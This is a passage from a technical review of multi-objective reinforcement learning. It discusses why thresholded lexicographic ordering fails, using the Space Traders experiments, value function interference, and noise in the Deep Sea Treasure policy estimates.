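The experiments also included variants of the task. One adds a stop on the direct outward flight, so the agent finds out about a failure later. Another swaps the flight times between the two planets, which makes the indirect outward flight and direct return the best choice. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy.

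| Method | Task | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Changed reward | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Changed reward | Extra stop | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics from all episodes | Original | 20 | 15 |
| Statistics from all episodes | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
| Whole policy | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Whole policy | Swapped times | 19 | 13 |
| Whole policy | Extra stop | 20 | 10 |

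The changed reward fails when the extra stop is added because the penalty no longer falls on the first flight, so the expected reward so far is zero again at planet B. The statistics fail when the times are swapped because they include exploratory flights, which make planet B look harder to reach than it is under the agent's best policy. A direct return therefore appears too risky.

Only choosing a whole policy at once worked in every version, which confirms that choosing one flight at a time was the main cause of failure. But this method can't be scaled up, because the number of policies grows too quickly. With three actions, there are nine policies for two states and 59,049 for ten. The last three rows also give the cleanest measure of noise, because the method itself is sound. A constant learning rate made it fail in six to ten of 20 runs.

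The size of this effect is plausible. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate is roughly a running average of recent trips. For a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The threshold of 0.88 is only 0.02 below the true value, so the estimate should fall below it about one time in six. In one run, the estimate for a policy with a true success rate of 81 per cent passed the threshold twice because of lucky trips.

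Ding and colleagues didn't test an unattainable threshold, but its effect in this task is predictable. If the threshold were above 1, the agent would maximise its chance of success and take two indirect flights. These flights never fail, so the estimates for them would approach 1 without noise and stay above the others. Learning would be more stable than with the attainable threshold of 0.88, but the trip would take 22 units instead of 14.5.

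Other methods avoid the one-flight-at-a-time problem. Ding and colleagues cite Vincent's K-learning (2024), which learns separate values for every possible history. It finds the best policy in most runs, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues also recommend policy-gradient methods, which improve the policy as a whole.

The Space Traders results directly concern thresholded orders, but Ding and colleagues argue that the underlying problem also affects other non-linear ways of scoring average returns, because the value of an action then depends on what happens in episodes that never reach that action. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem.

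### Averages that match no real outcome

A second line of work considers non-linear scores in general. Vamplew and colleagues describe *value function interference*, in which an agent averages different outcomes and then scores the average. Their example has three objectives, and the score is twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and each outcome scores 14 − 5 = 9. The average outcome is (7, −3, −3), which scores 5. Another action always yields (8, −3, −3) and scores 7.

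If the designer cares about the score of each outcome, the first action is better. But the agent stores only the average, so it ranks the second higher. In experiments, almost every run with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong action.

The same thing can happen when the environment isn't random. Suppose the two outcomes worth 9 come from two different actions in a later state. The actions tie, so an agent that breaks ties at random takes each about half the time. The value learned for the earlier state is then the average of the two outcomes, which scores 5, and the agent avoids a route that would always have scored 9. When Vamplew and colleagues made the agent break ties in a fixed way, it chose the wrong policy in almost 30 per cent fewer of all their trials.

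Under a thresholded order, randomly choosing between tied policies can't change their rank if the environment is deterministic and the agent judges the whole episode by unclipped values. Two policies tie on an objective only if both reach its threshold or both have exactly the same value. The average of their values then also reaches the threshold or equals the shared value, so the mixture ranks the same as either policy.

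Fixed tie-breaking didn't remove all the failures, and Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent's choice of best action was still changing. They tested this by making one of the tied actions worse by as little as 0.0001. The agent then found the best policy in almost all runs.

Noise in the value estimates can keep changing which action a thresholded agent prefers, which also changes the values that earlier states learn. Suppose the threshold on the first objective is 10, and a later state offers two actions with returns of (10, 5) and (9.9, 50). Only the first action meets the threshold, but noise sometimes makes the second appear to meet it too. If the agent switches between them equally often, the earlier state learns an average of (9.95, 27.5), which misses the threshold. The agent may then prefer another route worth (10, 0), although it could have had (10, 5) by going to the later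 state and always taking the first action. Agents with neural networks may be especially vulnerable, since Schaul and colleagues found in 2022 that their preferred actions change extremely often during training.

Vamplew and colleagues also compared scoring methods and found that thresholded ordering led to the most mistakes. They took ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure, added the same error to all their values, and had an agent choose among them 1,000 times with varying weights or thresholds. The agent always chose correctly with a weighted sum, because a shared error leaves the order unchanged. With thresholded ordering, it made many mistakes even when the error was small, and almost every choice was wrong when the error was largest. A third method, which measures the distance from an ideal point, came in between.

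In one case, the time limit was 13 steps and a policy took 14 steps to collect a treasure of 18.5. An error of 2.5 made it appear to take 11.5 steps, which moved it from eighth place to first. A limit of 0 steps would be unattainable, since even the fastest policy takes one. With that limit, a shared error of less than 1 would change nothing, and the agent would correctly choose the fastest policy. With an error of 2.5, any policy of one or two steps would appear to meet the limit, and the agent would choose among those by treasure size.
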